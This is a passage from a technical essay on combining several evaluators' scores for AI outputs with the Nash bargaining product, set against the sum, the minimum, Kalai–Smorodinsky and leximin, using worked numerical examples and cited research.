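This argument does not use convexity, which fits Mariotti's claim that his result is far more robust than Nash's to changes in the kinds of problem considered. The argument's weak point is that it swaps two evaluators' gains, which compares those gains in some unit. The argument works only if this comparison matters morally whatever unit we pick. Someone who thinks only one unit is right would apply the principle in that unit alone.

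### Logarithms and weights

Because the logarithm turns products into sums, maximising the product is the same as maximising

Σ log(uᵢ(y) − dᵢ).

The derivative of each term with respect to uᵢ(y) is 1/(uᵢ(y) − dᵢ), so a small improvement for an evaluator has a weight equal to the inverse of that evaluator's current gain. At B, the three evaluators' gains above their worst outputs are 9, 2.4 and 1.6, so their weights are 0.11, 0.42 and 0.63. Raising any evaluator's gain by 1% adds the same amount to the total, whatever units the evaluators use.

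The line in Nash's proof shows that, when the feasible set is convex, the outcome with the largest product of gains also has the largest weighted sum of utilities, where each evaluator's weight is 1 divided by its gain at that outcome. These weights depend on the chosen outcome, whereas range and variance normalisation set them beforehand.

A weighted version of the rule maximises Π (uᵢ(y) − dᵢ)^wᵢ, where each wᵢ is positive. Evaluator i's marginal weight is then wᵢ divided by its gain. If we drop symmetry, the other three axioms lead to this family of rules, as Treutlein (2023) explains in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Symmetry represented equal bargaining skill in Nash's theory, but applying it to evaluators is a decision to give them equal standing. A developer with two reward models trained on nearly the same data could reasonably give each an exponent of 1/2. In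 the running example, with gains still measured from the worst outputs, evaluator 3 would need an exponent of about 6.5 for C to overtake B.

### Ranking options from a worst state

*The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) assumes a special option, the origin, that is one of the worst for every individual. It shows that ranking options by the product of individuals' gains over the origin is the only method that satisfies its criteria for a reasonable ranking.

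The bargaining solution selects one outcome and measures utility gains from a disagreement point. That point may be better for some party than many of the feasible outcomes, and the rule excludes those outcomes. The social welfare function instead measures gains from an origin where nobody can be worse off, so it ranks every option.

None of the four candidates could be the origin, because D is worst for evaluators 1 and 2 but best for evaluator 3. A developer could instead use a text that every evaluator regards as terrible, such as a page of random characters. But an extremely bad origin makes the product behave almost like a sum. Suppose the origin is a distance cᵢ below some ordinary output for evaluator i, and let xᵢ be the difference between another output and the ordinary one. If xᵢ is small compared with cᵢ, then

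log(cᵢ + xᵢ) ≈ log cᵢ + xᵢ/cᵢ.

The rule therefore approximately maximises a weighted sum, with weights 1/cᵢ. An evaluator has less influence the further its utility for random characters falls below its utility for ordinary answers, relative to how much its utilities for ordinary answers differ.

### What takes the place of disagreement

Nash assumed that the two parties are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally good at bargaining. A reward model only scores texts and cannot make or refuse offers, so a developer who uses the Nash product has to decide what counts as disagreement.

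Without a disagreement point, no rule can satisfy all of Nash's axioms. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) cites several proofs, and a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows why. By symmetry and efficiency, the rule must pick (½, ½). If the options shrink to the smaller triangle with corners (½, 0), (1, 0) and (½, ½), contraction independence requires the rule to pick (½, ½) again. But subtracting ½ from party 1's utilities and then doubling both parties' utilities turns the smaller triangle into the original one, so scale invariance requires the rule to pick (¾, ¼) from the smaller triangle. A fixed disagreement point avoids the contradiction because the rescaling would move it too, and the rescaled problem would then differ from the original.

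Vartiainen proposes choosing the outcome and the reference point together, by picking the two feasible points whose utility differences have the largest product. He proves that, for two parties, only this method satisfies suitably extended versions of Nash's axioms. The reference point always lies on the boundary of the feasible set, so the worst available options can affect which outcome wins, which is awkward if those options are just bad samples from a generator.

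A developer could more simply set the disagreement point using a refusal, the unaligned model's answer, or each evaluator's worst candidate. The next table shows the product of gains in each case, with invented scores for the first two. A dash marks a candidate that some evaluator scores below the disagreement point.

| Disagreement point | Scores of evaluators 1, 2, 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
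| Each evaluator's worst candidate | 0, 1, −2 | 0 | 34.56 | 18 | 0 |
| Refusal | −5, −2, −8 | 630 | 574.56 | 390 | 150 |
| Unaligned model's answer | 1, 1.5, −0.5 | — | 1.52 | 1.8 | — |

B, A and C win in turn, although the evaluators' scores for the four candidates never change.

A refusal is the disagreement point closest to Nash's idea, because a system can decline to answer when its evaluators can't agree. It works badly on prompts where some evaluator scores refusing highest. If a safety classifier scores a refusal above every candidate, no candidate gives the classifier a gain, and the system must refuse. This may be correct when someone asks for help with a poison, but not when the classifier is merely overcautious.

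The unaligned model's answer is what the user would have received without aggregation. Some machine-learning methods use a comparable baseline. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats training a predictor that is fair to several groups as a bargaining problem, with each group's results under a baseline predictor as the disagreement point. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes earlier work by Navon and colleagues in which the tasks a model is learning are the players in a bargaining problem over the next change to its parameters, and disagreement means no change. In *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), the training objectives first compete until they reach an approximate equilibrium, and their losses there become the disagreement levels.

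The argument for such a baseline is that nobody should lose from the compromise. Treutlein makes this argument about distant agents who cannot communicate but may still benefit from cooperating. In one of his examples, two players get 0 each by default, but maximising the sum of their variance-normalised utilities selects an outcome worth −1 to one and 3 to the other. He argues that a rational player would refuse to take part. Evaluators cannot refuse, so for them the argument has to rest on fairness. Fairness matters for a group of users, who can reasonably object if a new way of choosing answers serves them worse than the old model did, but not for a style checker.

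Even for people, the baseline may be unfair. If the unaligned model learned from text written mostly by one group, its answers probably suit that group, and measuring gains from those answers preserves the group's advantage. Vartiainen similarly notes that authors writing about arbitration typically don't explain why their chosen disagreement point should be what happens if the parties fail to agree.

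The easiest disagreement point to compute uses each evaluator's score for its worst candidate, since this requires no extra text. But D is the worst candidate for evaluators 1 and 2, and A is the worst for evaluator 3, so the resulting scores of 0, 1 and −2 don't belong to any single output, and no failure to agree could produce them. This disagreement point also depends on which candidates are on the menu, which breaks contraction independence. If we remove A, which would not have won, evaluator 3's worst candidate becomes B. B's product then drops to 0, and C wins with 5 × 2 × 0.2 = 2.

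Parties may also try to change the disagreement point. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* notes that players can strengthen their position by improving their own fallback. In the table's second row, evaluator 3 could change the winner from A to B by scoring the refusal at −6 instead of −8. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to bargaining with threats, where the parties choose what they will do if talks fail. Treutlein shows that using threats as the disagreement point can leave a player worse off than if both had pursued their own interests. He suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion and so should not use a threat as the baseline for measuring gains.

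### The veto at zero gain

If an evaluator gains nothing from an output, the product is zero however much the others gain. A gives evaluators 1 and 2 their best possible scores, but if we measure gains from each evaluator's worst candidate, evaluator 3 gains zero from A, so A can't beat B. Changing the exponents doesn't help, since zero to any positive power is zero.

Measuring utility from each evaluator's worst output gives every evaluator a veto over at least one output, which becomes a problem when there are many evaluators. Suppose there are four outputs, and each of ten evaluators independently has a random one as their worst. The chance that a particular output is nobody's worst is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. More than three quarters of the time, every output has a product of zero, so the rule can't choose between them. Real evaluators usually agree more about which outputs are bad, but a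 single eccentric evaluator can still block an output that everyone else likes.

A veto can protect a group from plans made at its expense, but it can also prevent agreement. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested this by having a language model play three representatives, each trying to get the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose the plan to put forward, and all three voted. Under unanimity, a single vote against the plan gave every group its fallback payoff. Ali ran 12 games with GPT-4.1, playing each one twice with different conditions for the messages. When a majority was enough, the representatives approved 15 of their 24 offers, and every approved offer left one group worse off. When the vote had to be unanimous, they approved only two offers, and both made every group better off.

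In 60 later games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, two of the four plans would have benefited every group, but the representatives agreed on such a plan only 6 times. The number rose to 31 when the representative choosing the plan could see how many groups would gain from each one. The representatives approved every offer that helped all the groups, so they missed agreements because no such plan was offered. A program that calculates the Nash product for every candidate would not overlook a mutually beneficial one in this way, although the generator might fail to produce one.

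The fallback payoffs in these games were what the groups would really receive, so voting against a loss made sense. A veto is also reasonable if the disagreement point is a minimum the developer wants to guarantee, such as a level of safety. It is much harder to defend when a gain of zero only means that an evaluator likes the other samples slightly better. Adding a floor to the gains can soften the veto.

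### Does scale invariance ignore intensity?

The Nash product treats an evaluator who cares intensely and one who hardly cares alike if their gains have the same ratios. A disagreement point outside the menu can recover some of the lost information about intensity, as a blank reply did for reference normalisation. For example, the nearly indifferent version of evaluator 3 has scores 100 times smaller and rates a blank reply 10 points below its worst candidate. Measured from the blank reply, its gains from A, B, C and D are 10, 10.016, 10.018 and 10.04. These differ by at most 0.4%, so evaluator 3 has almost no influence on the product. If the other evaluators' gains are still measured from their worst candidates, A now wins with a product of 400 to B's 216.

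The product still gives no way to compare one evaluator's concern about the blank reply with another's. If switching between two answers halves the gain of the evaluator worried about a dangerous dose and doubles the gain of the one that dislikes long paragraphs, the product stays the same. Treutlein defends scale invariance by arguing that a solution should not depend on which of several equivalent utility functions we use. A developer can still explicitly give the safety evaluator more weight by giving its gain a larger exponent. If the disagreement point is outside the menu, this need not distort the choice on harmless prompts, because the safety evaluator's gains hardly differ between candidates there and even a large exponent has little effect.

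## The main alternatives to the Nash product

When gains are measured from each evaluator's worst candidate, the Nash product selects B in the running example, with range-normalised gains of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Allowing lotteries over the four outputs doesn't change this. If each evaluator's gain is divided by its gain at B, the gains sum to 3 for B, 2.78 for A, 2.51 for C and 2.5 for D, so no lottery has a larger product than B. The main alternatives are the sum, the minimum and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and none of them selects B from the same scores.

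### The sum and Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each evaluator ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility, as if a single planner had made it.
- If every evaluator is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

The conclusion is that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the evaluators' utilities plus a constant:

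U(y) = λ₀ + Σ λᵢuᵢ(y).

By the third premise, the planner's value for a lottery depends only on the evaluators' expected utilities from it. Suppose a fifth output had a normalised score of 0.5 from every evaluator. Each evaluator would be indifferent between this output and a fair coin toss between A and D, so the planner must be indifferent too. By the second premise, the planner must then value the output exactly halfway between A and D. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so the planner's value must be a weighted sum of the evaluators' expected utilities, plus a constant.

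Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in several ways. They also strengthen the third premise so that the planner prefers any lottery that is better for some evaluator and worse for none. This lets them take every weight to be positive.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights on the normalised scores, A wins 2.0 to 1.9, but if evaluator 3 counts double, B wins 2.3 to 2.0.

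### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem is about numbers representing preferences over lotteries, which may not measure welfare, and John Weymark later developed this objection. Suppose each person's welfare is w, but the utility that represents their choices between lotteries is log w. Harsanyi's premises then require the planner to maximise a sum of logarithms of welfare, which is the same as maximising a product of welfare levels. The theorem would still hold, but the planner would not be maximising total welfare.

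Harsanyi replied that the risks a person will take for something show how much it matters to them. This is plausible for some choices, but two people who want something equally may differ in how much they dislike risk. For a developer, the objection affects how to describe the rule more than which rule to use. If the three premises hold, the developer must still maximise some weighted sum of the evaluators' utilities.

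Another objection rejects the second premise. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people with equal claims. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin is better than handing the item to one of them, because it gives both a chance. An arbitrator who maximises expected utility cannot agree, since the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two results and cannot exceed both.

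Peitler (2024) defends the premise in *Rational Bargaining* by suggesting that the coin toss appeals to us for other reasons. People may value a public procedure that treats them alike, in which case a public toss is a different outcome from a secret draw. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Peitler asks whether a secret toss by an unbiased arbitrator would still seem better than a direct choice. A language model's random draw is usually secret, because the user sees only one answer.

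The third premise is less convincing when evaluators disagree about facts. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives an example in which an act has one of two results, depending on the state of the world. Two people want different results, and each thinks the one they want is 90% likely. Both expect a utility of 0.9 from the act, but for incompatible reasons, so their agreement is weak evidence that the act is good. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that when both beliefs and utilities differ, a planner who respects all such agreements must adopt one person's preferences. Harsanyi's setting avoids this because everyone accepts the same probabilities. That assumption is reasonable for a draw from a known lottery over outputs, but not for predictions of what will happen if a user follows the advice in an output.

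### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism supplies the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open by giving every range-normalised utility a weight of 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in 1999 that it is the only rule satisfying a set of axioms that, as Brandl puts it, roughly weaken Arrow's conditions. The most important change is to Arrow's independence condition. Suppose two evaluators give option P utilities of 1 and 0, Q 0 and 1, and R t and t. Arrow's condition requires the same social ranking for every t between 0 and 1, since each evaluator's order stays the same. But R seems the worst of the three when t is nearly 0 and the best when t is nearly 1.

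Dhillon and Mertens's weaker condition applies only to redundant options. An option is redundant if every evaluator finds it exactly as good as the same lottery over the remaining options. Changing evaluators' preferences over redundant options must not affect how society ranks the others.

Peitler and Schlag separate two assumptions in Arrow's framework: that preferences over options outside the menu don't matter, and that removing options from the menu doesn't change the ranking of those that remain. An expected-utility planner who satisfies the Pareto condition and treats evaluators alike can't satisfy both. Weakening either assumption makes aggregation possible, and the two choices lead to different forms of relative utilitarianism.

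The weaker versions rely on comparable options. An option is comparable to a set if each evaluator's utility for it lies between that evaluator's lowest and highest utilities in the set. If the requirement is only that removing comparable options doesn't change the planner's ranking, the rule must normalise each evaluator's scores over the menu. If the requirement is only that the ranking doesn't depend on preferences over comparable options outside the menu, the rule must normalise over all possible options. Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n evaluators, and a model can write far more texts than that.

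Normalising over the menu lets a losing output change the winner. Suppose the generator also produces an output that evaluators 1, 2 and 3 score at 5, −3 and 0. This doubles evaluator 2's range and so halves its normalised preference for A over B. The sums become 2.0 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.0 for the new output, so B replaces A as the winner.

On a menu of two, the rule is a majority vote, because each evaluator with a preference gives one output 1 and the other 0. Peitler and Schlag discuss a case, due to David Pearce, of five kindergarten children. In the first option, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Normalising over these two options selects the first by four to one. Normalising over a wider set that includes options where each of the other children dies makes the extra toy almost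 worthless by comparison.

The wider set solves this problem but is hard to define for a text generator. A developer would need each evaluator's score for the worst and best texts the model could write. The worst might be so bad that ordinary answers all got nearly the same score. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu for bargaining and the wider set for policymaking, where a planner makes a series of decisions that should be consistent.

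Peitler also derives relative utilitarianism as a bargaining rule, with each party's disagreement utility set to 0 and its best available utility to 1. The central axiom, "no benefit of randomization", requires that an option that wins without lotteries still be among the winners when lotteries are allowed. The Nash product violates this axiom if we leave out evaluator 2. It then selects B when choosing among single outputs, with a product of 0.36. When lotteries are allowed, it selects the lottery that gives B with probability 5/6 and D with probability 1/6, which has a product of 0.375, so B for certain is no longer a winner. The normalised sum selects B in both cases.

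The drawback of relative utilitarianism is that it does not account for how gains are distributed. Output A reaches its total of 2.0 by giving evaluators 1 and 2 their full possible gain and evaluator 3 none. The rule would rank it equal to an output that gave each evaluator two thirds of its possible gain.

### The minimum and leximin

The minimum, or maximin rule, selects the output whose worst-off evaluator has the largest gain:

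maximise minᵢ gᵢ(y), where gᵢ is evaluator i's gain.

Its best-known defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) summarises the argument. People choose a social policy behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be, and it must be a policy they can still accept once they find out. Rawls argued that nobody could rationally accept being worst off unless the worst-off person would have done even worse under every other policy. Harsanyi used a similar veil but argued that if you are equally likely to be anyone, you should maximise your expected utility, which means maximising the average utility.

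Rawls's argument requires the chooser to be extremely cautious. In the running example, maximizing the minimum gain among single outputs selects C over B, which raises evaluator 3's gain from 0.4 to 0.45 but lowers evaluator 1's from 0.9 to 0.5 and evaluator 2's from 0.6 to 0.5. Rawls intended his principle only for designing social institutions and distributing goods that any rational person would want, so applying it to style preferences needs a separate argument.

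The minimum can also tie an output with a better one. It treats gains of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5, 0.5) as equally good, although the second is better for one evaluator and worse for none. Leximin, the lexicographic refinement of this rule, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest gains, then the third-lowest, and so on. Leximin is therefore Pareto efficient, but any improvement for the worst-off evaluator still outweighs any loss to those who remain better off.

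Applying the minimum to unscaled quantities can produce strange results. *Maximin Relative Improvement* uses age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. Age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. One existing method minimises the larger of the two groups' shortfalls from their own best predictor. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement, but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline, by 74% of their possible improvement. Maximising the smaller improvement, with each measured as a fraction of the group's possible improvement, gave both groups 57%.

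This result illustrates the difference in scale but can't show which rule is fairer, because the second method equalises the fractions by design. The problem seems common, since only 27% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature had possible improvements within a factor of 1.25 of each other.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Equalising fractions of possible gains is the idea behind a bargaining rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. For two parties, it selects the Pareto-efficient point where

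(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂).

Here mᵢ is the most that party i could get without making the other party worse off than at the disagreement point d. Changing a party's zero point or unit has no effect on its fraction, so the rule is scale-invariant.

For evaluators 1 and 3 alone, the rule chooses B with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3, which gives both a normalised gain of 0.6. The Nash product gives them 0.75 and 0.5, and the normalised sum gives them 0.9 and 0.4.

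Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Pareto efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, new options can't leave a party worse off if the disagreement point and the other party's highest possible gain stay the same. The Nash product violates it. Suppose lotteries are allowed and three outputs give two evaluators gains of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). The Nash product selects the third. If the generator then adds a fourth output with gains of (1, 0.7), the Nash product selects that one, and evaluator 2's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7, even though the new menu offers evaluator 2 at least as much as before for any gain that evaluator 1 might get. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now mixes the second and fourth outputs, giving each evaluator an expected gain of about 0.77.

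Whether this counts against the Nash product depends on what evaluators are entitled to. If a richer menu should benefit everyone, the product is unfair to evaluator 2. A defender can answer that evaluator 2 gives up 0.05 so that evaluator 1 can gain 0.25, and that no evaluator was entitled to the utility it got from the previous menu.

The drawback of monotonicity is that a party's favourite option affects the outcome even when the rule gives it no probability. In the example with evaluators 1 and 3, suppose A is removed but the disagreement point stays the same. Evaluator 1's best gain drops from 1 to 0.9, so a gain of 0.6 is now a larger fraction of its best. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore reduces B's probability from 2/3 to 5/8, and evaluator 3's gain rises from 0.6 to 0.625. Luce and Raiffa objected to contraction independence because they thought a solution should respond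 in this way.

### The failure with three evaluators

The obvious extension to more parties finds the largest fraction β that all of them can get at once. In the running example with all three evaluators, the normalised gains of evaluators 2 and 3 add up to 1 for A, B and D and 0.95 for C, so no lottery can give both of them more than 0.5. A fair coin toss between A and D gives all three evaluators exactly 0.5, so the extended rule selects it. But choosing B with probability 5/6 and D with probability 1/6 gives them 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, so equalising the fractions loses a quarter of evaluator 1's possible gain without helping the other two.

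*Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives a similar example in which the extended rule selects gains of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) although (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) is available. Leximin on normalised gains avoids this waste and selects the lottery over B and D in the running example. For two parties, it coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

No other extension can recover all the original axioms, because Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that no rule for three or more parties is Pareto efficient, symmetric, scale-invariant and individually monotonic. Suppose two outputs give three evaluators gains of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and disagreement gives them nothing. Every efficient lottery gives evaluator 3 a gain of 1. Now add an output with gains of (1, 1, 0). The problem becomes symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give everyone 2/3. Evaluator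 3's gain falls from 1 to 2/3, even though no output was removed and each evaluator's best possible gain is still 1.

Haruo Imai's 1983 characterisation of leximin avoids this problem by weakening monotonicity, as *Maximin Relative Improvement* explains. The weaker axiom protects an evaluator from losing only when the new options don't change the combinations of gains available to the other evaluators. In the example above, evaluators 1 and 2 could not both get 1 before the third output was added, so the axiom allows evaluator 3 to lose. Imai also requires that the choice stay the same when other options are removed, if each evaluator's best gain and the disagreement point don't change.

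### One family of rules

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to a single family of generalised means. For positive gains, the family maximises

Σ gᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and Σ log gᵢ if α = 1.

The parameter α, which is zero or more, measures aversion to inequality. Setting it to 0 gives the sum and setting it to 1 gives the product. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches the minimum.

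Chen and Hooker describe α as setting the rate at which one evaluator's gain can be traded for another's. If evaluator i has a smaller gain than evaluator j, a small increase for i offsets a decrease for j that is (gⱼ/gᵢ)^α times as large. At B, evaluators 1 and 3 have gains of 0.9 and 0.4, so raising evaluator 3's gain by 0.01 offsets a loss to evaluator 1 of 0.01 under the sum, 0.0225 under the product and about 0.05 when α is 2.

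With normalised gains and single outputs, A wins until α reaches about 0.125, B wins from there until about 6.4, and C wins beyond that. The choice of B does not depend on setting α to exactly 1, so a developer who wants a compromise does not need a precise view about inequality.

Chen and Hooker's main criticism of the family is that α has no clear meaning outside the formula, so it's hard to say what value a practical problem needs. Scale invariance is a reason to choose α = 1, which gives the Nash product. For any other α, multiplying evaluator i's gains by aᵢ multiplies its term by aᵢ^(1−α), which acts as a weight. If normalisation has already fixed the units, scale invariance is no longer a reason to prefer α = 1 to nearby values.

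### A cautious party divides a pie

Attitudes to risk affect all three kinds of rule. Suppose two people divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. The first gets a share x and has utility x. The second gets the rest and has utility √(1 − x), so the second is cautious and would rather have half the pie for certain than toss a coin for all of it.

The Nash product is x√(1 − x). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 1/x = 1/(2(1 − x)), so the product is largest at x = 2/3 and the cautious person gets a third of the pie. Both people's best utility is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets x = √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.618. The sum of the utilities is largest at x = 3/4. Peitler and Schlag plot a more extreme case in which the cautious person's utility is their share raised to the power 2/5. The table gives the cautious person's share in both cases.

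| Rule | Square root | Power 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised sum | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Nash product | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.35 |

If neither person were cautious, the last two rules would divide the pie equally. Caution reduces the second person's share because a small amount of pie already gives them much of their possible utility, so more pie raises it slowly. Of the three rules, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them the largest share, but it is still less than half.

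This result makes some sense in a real negotiation, since a cautious person will accept less to avoid the risk of no deal. Evaluators of AI outputs face no such risk. If a reward model's scores rise steeply among poor answers and flatten among good ones, the shape may come from how consistently its annotators picked the better answer. All three rules would still give that evaluator less, as they would a cautious person.

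### What people choose as a compromise

Axioms and thought experiments rest partly on their authors' intuitions. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) instead tested the intuitions of adults in the United States. Participants imagined that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. Each proposal gave each group a benefit, such as a cheaper medical visit, a shorter wait or more years of life, and participants chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, while another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

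In the main experiment, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios, so the researchers selected some of those and added others where the rules agreed. Some participants saw charts. In the area chart, the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area. In the three-dimensional volume chart, the proposal with the highest product was the largest box. Each condition had 102 participants, who gave 216 responses where the rules disagreed and 132 where they agreed. Random guessing would select each proposal a third of the time.

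| Charts shown | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Third proposal | Shared choice when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

Participants clearly preferred the product's choices to the sum's in every condition. The charts don't seem to have biased them toward the product, because support for it was highest with the chart designed to display the sum. The results without charts are less reliable, since only 42% chose the proposal that both rules favoured when there was one. Participants also preferred the product's choices to those of the minimum, and to those of a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every penalty size where that rule and the product disagreed.

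These results are good evidence that people asked for a compromise dislike leaving one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence for the Nash product itself. Moore and colleagues treated dollars and years as utilities, but a participant may think that the first $50 saved matters more than the next $50. If that participant adds the logarithms of the savings, this ranks the options the same way as multiplying the savings. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish someone who multiplies utilities from someone who adds utilities that rise more slowly as benefits grow.

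The design also doesn't test the product's main theoretical advantage, which is that it can be used when evaluators' scales might not match. All three groups' benefits had the same unit and started from zero. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged participants to look for something that every group could accept. Even if everyone shared their preference, that would only show which rule people find fair. A developer may have good reason to respect that preference, but it would not settle whether Harsanyi's premises or Nash's axioms are correct.

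Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice of rule matters in existing data. The sum and product gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists values for and against an action. They also differed in 0.7% of 12,600 cases from Moral Machine, a survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Moore and colleagues describe these figures as rough because they depend on how one turns each dataset into utilities.

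### Rules and axioms compared

A rule satisfies contraction independence if it maximises a formula that doesn't change with the menu. The raw sum, the product and the raw minimum do this when the disagreement point is fixed. Rules that divide by each evaluator's best available gain fail the axiom because removing an evaluator's favourite output changes the divisor. In the table, the disagreement point is each evaluator's score for its worst candidate, and it stays fixed when the menu changes. The "Expected utility" column shows whether the rule ranks lotteries by expected utility, as Harsanyi's planner does. The last two columns give the rule's choice in the running example, first from single outputs and then with lotteries. The Kalai–Smorodinsky row has a dash in the single-output column because no single output gives all three evaluators equal fractions of their best available gains.

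| Rule | Pareto efficient | Scale-invariant | Contraction independence | Monotonicity, two evaluators | Expected utility | Single output | With lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | A | A |
| Relative utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | A | A |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | B | B |
| Minimum of raw gains | Weak form only | No | Yes | Yes, ties aside | No | C | Several tie |
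| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Two evaluators only | Yes | No | Yes | No | — | 1/2 A, 1/2 D |
| Leximin of normalised gains | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | C | 5/6 B, 1/6 D |

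## One output, a lottery, or a policy across many prompts

Nash's proof requires a convex set of possible gains, but the gains from a set of finished texts are separate points, which don't form a convex set. A developer can choose a single text anyway, draw one by lottery, or choose the answers to many prompts together. The developer can use the product of gains to make any of these choices, but it has different properties in each case and can lead to different answers.

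### Finite menus

Suppose one text gives two evaluators gains of (3, 1) and the only other text gives them (1, 3). Swapping the evaluators leaves this set of gains unchanged, so Nash's symmetry axiom requires the two evaluators to gain equally. Neither text gives them equal gains, so no rule that returns exactly one text can satisfy the axiom. The product of the gains is 3 for both texts, so maximizing it doesn't decide between them either.

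If the gains are instead (1, 1) and (2.5, 0.3), the product rule still selects (1, 1), because its product is 1 and the other's is 0.75. But Nash's proof no longer shows that every rule satisfying his axioms must select (1, 1). The proof requires that no available pair of gains sum to more than 2, and (2.5, 0.3) sums to 2.8.

Economists have repaired the theorem by giving up different parts of it. One repair lets the rule return several winners. Mamoru Kaneko characterised the set of all product maximisers this way in 1980, and Mariotti gave another characterisation in 1998. In their survey of this work, *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (2020), Xu and Yoshihara point out that Nash's symmetry axiom then splits into two requirements. Anonymity requires that if an outcome wins in a symmetric problem, every version of it with the parties swapped also wins. Equity requires that every winner in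 a symmetric problem give the parties equal gains. Returning both (3, 1) and (1, 3) satisfies anonymity but not equity.

For two evaluators with positive gains, anonymity, efficiency, scale invariance and contraction independence determine the rule on finite menus. Contraction independence here means that if options are removed and some winners remain, those are exactly the winners of the smaller menu. For example, tripling evaluator 2's gains turns a menu of (1, 1) and (2.5, 0.3) into (1, 3) and (2.5, 0.9). Adding the swapped versions, (3, 1) and (0.9, 2.5), makes the menu symmetric. Both evaluators prefer (3, 1) to (2.5, 0.9) and (1, 3) to (0.9, 2.5), so efficiency rules out the two worse options. At least one of (1, 3) and (3, 1) must win, so by anonymity both do. By contraction independence, (1, 3) is the only winner once the swapped options are removed, so by scale invariance (1, 1)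 is the only winner on the original menu.

The same steps work whenever one option has a larger product than another, because a suitable multiplier then exists, as in Mariotti's *Fair Bargains*. An option with a smaller product can't win on a larger menu either, because contraction independence would then require it to win against the product maximiser alone. The argument uses imaginary texts with swapped gains, which the generator may be unable to write, so a developer who cares only about menus that could occur may not accept axioms that apply to all menus.

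Another repair keeps a single winner but drops symmetry. Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, showed that if such a rule satisfies scale invariance and contraction independence, and always leaves everyone better off than disagreement would, it must maximise some weighted product of the evaluators' gains. The weights can change the result. For example, if evaluator 1's gain has an exponent of 2 and evaluator 2's has an exponent of 1, (2.5, 0.3) beats (1, 1) by 1.875 to 1.

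The weighted product may still leave a tie. Qin, Tan and Wong (2023), in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, describe rules that maximise one weighted product, then a second among the options still tied, and so on. With equal weights, gains of (3, 1) and (1, 3) tie, and a second round that favours evaluator 1 selects (3, 1). *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems* identifies the problems for which Nash's axioms, without symmetry, determine a single-valued rule except for its weights. Roughly, the feasible set must become convex when we replace gains with their logarithms. A typical menu of separate texts is still a set of separate points after that change, so the result doesn't cover it.

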